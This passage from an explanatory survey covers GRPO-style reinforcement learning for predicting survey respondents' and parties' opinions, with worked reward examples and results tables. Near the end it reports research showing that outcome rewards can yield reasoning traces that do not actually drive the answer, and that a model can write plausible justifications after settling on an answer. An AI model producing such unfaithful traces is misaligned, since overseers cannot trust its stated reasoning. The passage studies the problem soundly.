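| 1 | 88%, 2%, 10% | 46% | 20% |
| 4 | 73%, 5%, 21% | 68% | 59% |
| 16 | 56%, 13%, 31% | 89% | 97% |

More tries bring the shares closer to the real ones, but they also let more lucky guesses through.

For any one answer, the traces that filtering keeps follow P(r | x, a), the same distribution as oracle traces from an idealized writer with a hint. Filtering rules out reasons that the model would never have written without the answer, but which traces are kept still depends on the answer. Filtering also changes the share of traces with each answer. For these men, a student that learned perfectly from oracle traces would predict 50%, 20% and 30%, while one that learned perfectly from filtered traces would predict 73%, 5% and 21%.

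Ma and colleagues used the filtered traces only for a short warm-up of 18,400 examples before RLVR. They don't report how well the model predicted after the warm-up alone, so their results don't separate the warm-up's effect from that of the reinforcement learning.

### How RLVR works

The survey studies in this section use a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training record, it works like this:

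1. The model receives the question, with a profile if there is one, and writes several traces with answers. Ma and colleagues have it write eight, and Zhang and colleagues sixteen.
2. A program reads the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a match with the record and 0 otherwise.
3. The program compares each attempt with the others for the same record: advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
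4. Training makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much can change at once.
5. The updated model writes new attempts for the next records.

Suppose a man answered 2, and two of the model's eight attempts give the same answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the two matching attempts get an advantage of 1.6 and the other six get −0.5. If none of the eight had matched, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this man's answer. GRPO shares this weakness with filtering, where people whose answers the model never guesses also have no influence on it.

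GRPO handles traces that reach the right answer by luck better than filtering does. Suppose a trace predicts that a 42-year-old man will answer 2 because he wants to try something new. Filtering would add this trace to the training data whenever the man's real answer was 2. GRPO would also reward it for the three men who answered 2, but for the other seven it would make the trace less likely whenever another attempt did better.

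### Predicting groups and politicians

On OpinionQA, where the model has to pick a group's most common answer, RLVR was the most accurate method Zhang and colleagues tested. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Model | Untrained, asked to reason | SFT on bare answers | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Both gains over SFT were statistically significant, although Qwen's was under one point. On Value Kaleidoscope, RLVR also beat SFT on human-written reasons, by 2.4 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen. On OpinionQA, Llama with RLVR matched the accuracy of the other training methods using 25% to 30% of the training examples. But it wrote sixteen attempts for every example, so it didn't necessarily need less computing time.

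The task suits RLVR unusually well because a group has one most common answer, and a reward for exact matches is highest when the model gives that answer. The SFT and RLVR models also differed in more than their training method, since the SFT models answered directly and the RLVR models reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model with RLVR to answer without a trace, so some of the gain may come from the reinforcement learning rather than the reasoning.

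Berdoz and colleagues applied GRPO to the views of particular people and parties. They trained a separate model for each one, using some of its answers, and tested the model on other questions. The prompt mentions only a nationality, so the model has to learn the person's views from the training answers. There were three sets of data:

- 18 candidates in the 2023 Swiss national elections, with 48 yes-or-no questions each for training and 12 for testing
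- six German parties, with 646 to 760 training statements each and 30 test statements from a different questionnaire
- 21 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, with 67 training and 12 test questions each

The table gives macro-averaged F1 in percent. Random guessing scores 50 on the Swiss data and 33 on the German and American data, where answers could also be neutral.

| Data and model | Examples in the prompt, no training | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
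|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| Swiss, Qwen3 8B | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Swiss, Magistral 24B | 66.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| German, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 49.0 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| German, Qwen3 8B | 26.2 | 42.9 | 31.4 | 49.4 |
| German, Magistral 24B | 26.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| American, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| American, Qwen3 8B | 23.2 | 35.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
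| American, Magistral 24B | 19.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

SFT followed by GRPO scored highest in eight of the nine cases, but its SFT stage used arguments written with the answer known. For the Swiss and American data, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the arguments after being told which side to argue. The German data already contained the parties' explanations of their positions. With GRPO alone, the model writes its reasoning without seeing the answer, and this did worse than SFT in eight of the nine cases.

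In the German results, GRPO achieved little without the SFT stage. Always giving a party's most common training answer would be right about 61% of the time, based on the answer shares that Berdoz and colleagues list. (Their accuracy table gives 27.4% for this rule, but that is its F1 score.) GRPO alone was right 60.6% of the time with Llama and 53.2% with Qwen. With SFT first, the figures rose to 75.1% and 71.2%.

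Adding GRPO to SFT improved results, though part of the gain may come from longer training, because the combined recipe ran for 800 steps of each. The study also has no SFT or GRPO model that answers without reasoning. The experiments mainly show that GRPO improves a model that has already learned from written arguments, which is a narrower finding than the title's claim that reasoning boosts opinion alignment.

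The models were also generally worse at predicting the answers of people in the center and on the right than those of people on the left, and they had the most trouble with neutral answers. Among the American respondents, accuracy fell as the share of neutral answers rose, with a correlation of −0.68. People on the right gave the most neutral answers, but they were still harder to predict when Berdoz and colleagues left those answers out.

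To test whether the models' own political leanings made right-wing candidates harder to predict, the researchers reversed every answer by the Swiss candidates and trained new models. If leanings were the whole explanation, the right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to predict as the left-wing ones had been. They became easier to predict, but not that easy. With 18 candidates and 12 test questions each, this is only weak evidence that right-wing views are harder to learn.

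The political slant of the arguments used for SFT also affected predictions. Training on only progressive arguments made predictions clearly worse for right-wing candidates, with no consistent gain for left-wing ones. Conservative arguments likewise made predictions worse for left-wing candidates, but by less. The GRPO stage that followed SFT in these tests didn't reverse these losses.

### Replacing the reward for exact matches

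It is harder to design a reward for predicting individuals. If the model is rewarded for exact matches, the average reward for predicting an answer is the share of people who gave it. For the ten men, a model that always predicts 0 gets an average reward of 0.50, while one that predicts each answer as often as the men gave it gets only 0.38. The reward therefore pushes the model toward a single answer, in addition to any narrowing that the traces cause.

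*Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to draw from a stated distribution, points out that this task has no correct answer to check. But the reward affects GRPO only through the advantages, so researchers can replace the reward without changing the rest of the method.

One option is to have the model predict a share instead of a single answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, did this with choices between gambles. In one problem, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. Qwen2.5 7B had to reason and then predict what percentage would choose each option. The main reward was

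reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

After training on about 13,000 problems, the model had an average squared error of 0.0148 on new ones, down from 0.0694. SFT on the bare percentages reached 0.0144, so the traces made no significant difference to accuracy. Training with them took much more computation, though, because the model attempted each problem twelve times. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, reinforcement learning did much worse than SFT, with an error of 0.0526 against 0.0162. Gemma's traces rarely compared the average payoffs of the two options, while Qwen's often did.

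This reward needs many people's answers to the same problem. With only one person's answer, the actual share is either 0 or 1, so the reward favors overconfident predictions. If 70% of people choose B, a model that predicts 70% would receive an average reward of 0.58, while a model that predicts 100% would receive 0.70.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used a reward that works with single outcomes, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and the predicted probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average. Most of this error came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation in step 3. Without that division, the error fell to about 4 points,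 with nearly the same accuracy.

The division caused overconfidence by weakening the penalty for it. When a model's predictions cluster around a high probability, the rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. GRPO therefore divides the advantages by a larger number when a high prediction was wrong. Zhu and colleagues left out the division, while Berdoz and colleagues and Ma and colleagues kept it. Their models choose one answer instead of stating probabilities, so the effect may differ.

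### Rewarding the right spread

Ma and colleagues kept the single answers and added a reward for matching the spread of answers within demographic groups. While the model trains, they keep a running record of how often it gives each answer to each question for groups such as Republicans or people over 65. For questions without an ordered scale, the extra reward is

distributional reward = share of the group that gave this answer − share of the model's recent answers for the group

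The model gets a bonus for an answer it gives too rarely and a penalty for one it gives too often. For ordered scales, the bonus or penalty is based on cumulative shares. Each respondent belongs to many groups, so the program picks one at random for scoring. The record has to run across batches because each batch has only 16 respondents, spread over 174 questions. The model still gets the reward for exact matches, which has equal weight, and a small reward for using the right format.

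Suppose the ten men were one of these groups, the three options had no order, and the model currently gave 0 in 80% of cases, 1 in 5% and 2 in 15%.

| Answer | Average reward for exact matches | Distributional reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15 | 0.45 |

The most common answer now gets the lowest reward, so training pushes the model to give it less often. But the combined reward doesn't make the model fully match the human shares. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the total rewards for the three answers become equal when the model answers 0 in 67% of cases, 1 in 7% and 2 in 27%. These shares fall between the human shares and always answering 0.

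Ma and colleagues tested the method on new respondents to the training questions and on questions from another wave of the same panel. They used the subgroup correlation to check whether the predictions follow the real differences between groups. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Subgroup correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
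| **Known questions** | | | |
| Same distribution for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Untrained, asked to reason | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| SFT on group distributions, no trace | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| RLVR, exact matches only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| RLVR with distributional reward | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |
| **New questions** | | | |
| Same distribution for everyone | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
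| Untrained, asked to reason | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| SFT on group distributions, no trace | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| RLVR, exact matches only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| RLVR with distributional reward | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The distributional reward lowered the divergence by 34.5% on known questions and 14.6% on new ones, compared with RLVR that rewarded exact matches. It did so in all three runs. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

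RLVR for exact matches also reduced the divergence compared with the untrained model, despite favoring the most common answer. An untrained model may often favor an option that few people chose, in which case moving its predictions to the most common answer is an improvement. Training also stopped after about one pass through the data, well before the model could settle on a single answer for each profile.

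The first row for each set of questions is a rule that ignores demographics. It still scores well on divergence, so divergence alone is not enough to judge a predictor. For the new questions, the rule used the real distribution of answers, which no predictor would have. SFT on group distributions did almost as well on known questions, and its low subgroup correlation suggests it also made little use of the profiles.

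However, that SFT model is not a fair test of training without traces, because its target for each person was the answer distribution for one of their groups, chosen at random. For a very liberal Democrat from Ohio, the target might be the answers of everyone in the Midwest, which differ little from the overall pattern. SFT on each person's own answer, which Kolluri and colleagues used, would have been a stronger baseline, but Ma and colleagues didn't include it.

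Most of the gain in accuracy was also specific to the training questions. RLVR for exact matches raised accuracy over the untrained model by 11.7 points on those questions and 2.0 points on new ones. Kolluri and colleagues' models likewise improved much more on studies they had trained on than on new ones.

The distributional reward can correct the direction of a party difference, as it did on a question about gun violence. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said that easy legal access to guns contributes "a great deal". The model trained only for exact matches gave this answer for 46% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. With the distributional reward, the figures were 51% and 25%. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the test set had only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans for it.

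### Do the traces explain people's answers?

A reward for the final answer doesn't require the trace to contribute anything. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. They measured two things before and after RLVR:

- Causal importance is how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes when the researchers cut the trace short at different points. If it is near zero, the model had settled on the answer before it started reasoning.
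- Sufficiency is how often another model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together, after the researchers have deleted any statement of the answer.

With Qwen2.5 3B, causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency in 17, even though RLVR improved accuracy. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly. In tasks where both measures had ended low, direct answers were about 5 points more accurate on average than answers after a trace. In the other tasks, direct answers were 18 points less accurate.

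Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The gains in the survey studies are far smaller, under 20 points for both of Zhang and colleagues' models on OpinionQA. Surveys differ from puzzles, but a model could similarly learn to link "liberal" with an answer and write a plausible paragraph before giving that answer.

The only comparable result for surveys is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet infer Llama's answers from Llama's traces. Claude succeeded 70.3% of the time after RLVR, compared with 79.1% before any training. They attribute the drop to more balanced traces. In 20 mismatched traces from Value Kaleidoscope, they found phrases such as "on the other hand" and considerations on both sides. But Claude could also fail if Llama's answers depended little on its traces. Cutting the traces short would help distinguish these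 two explanations.

For the gambles, the traces affected the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's traces, without the final predictions, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they made the trained model continue from the untrained model's traces, its error rose to 0.0695, about the same as the untrained model's. Traces from the SFT models did not help the untrained model in this way.

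A trace can determine a prediction and still give the wrong reasons for people's behavior. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on invented data in which the only rule was a preference for the option with fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Aversion to complexity appeared more often in its traces as training went on, but rose only to about sixth place among the psychological mechanisms cited. The mechanisms cited more often had played no part in generating the data. The prompt described the task as predicting human choices, which may have encouraged the model to keep citing familiar theories.

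Some of the political traces are stranger. One of Berdoz and colleagues' German party models was given the statement that legalizing same-sex marriage is a good thing. Its trace began with the equality of couples, moved to protecting neighborhoods from street prostitution, and answered yes. A reward based on the final answer would be the same for this trace as for a coherent one that also answered yes.

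Yu and colleagues found two ways to tie answers more closely to traces. Training on as few as 64 traces from a stronger model before RLVR raised causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight tasks where it had been low. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. Both methods could make it easier to see how a model reached its prediction about a respondent, but neither can show whether the respondent had the same reasons, because the survey didn't record any.
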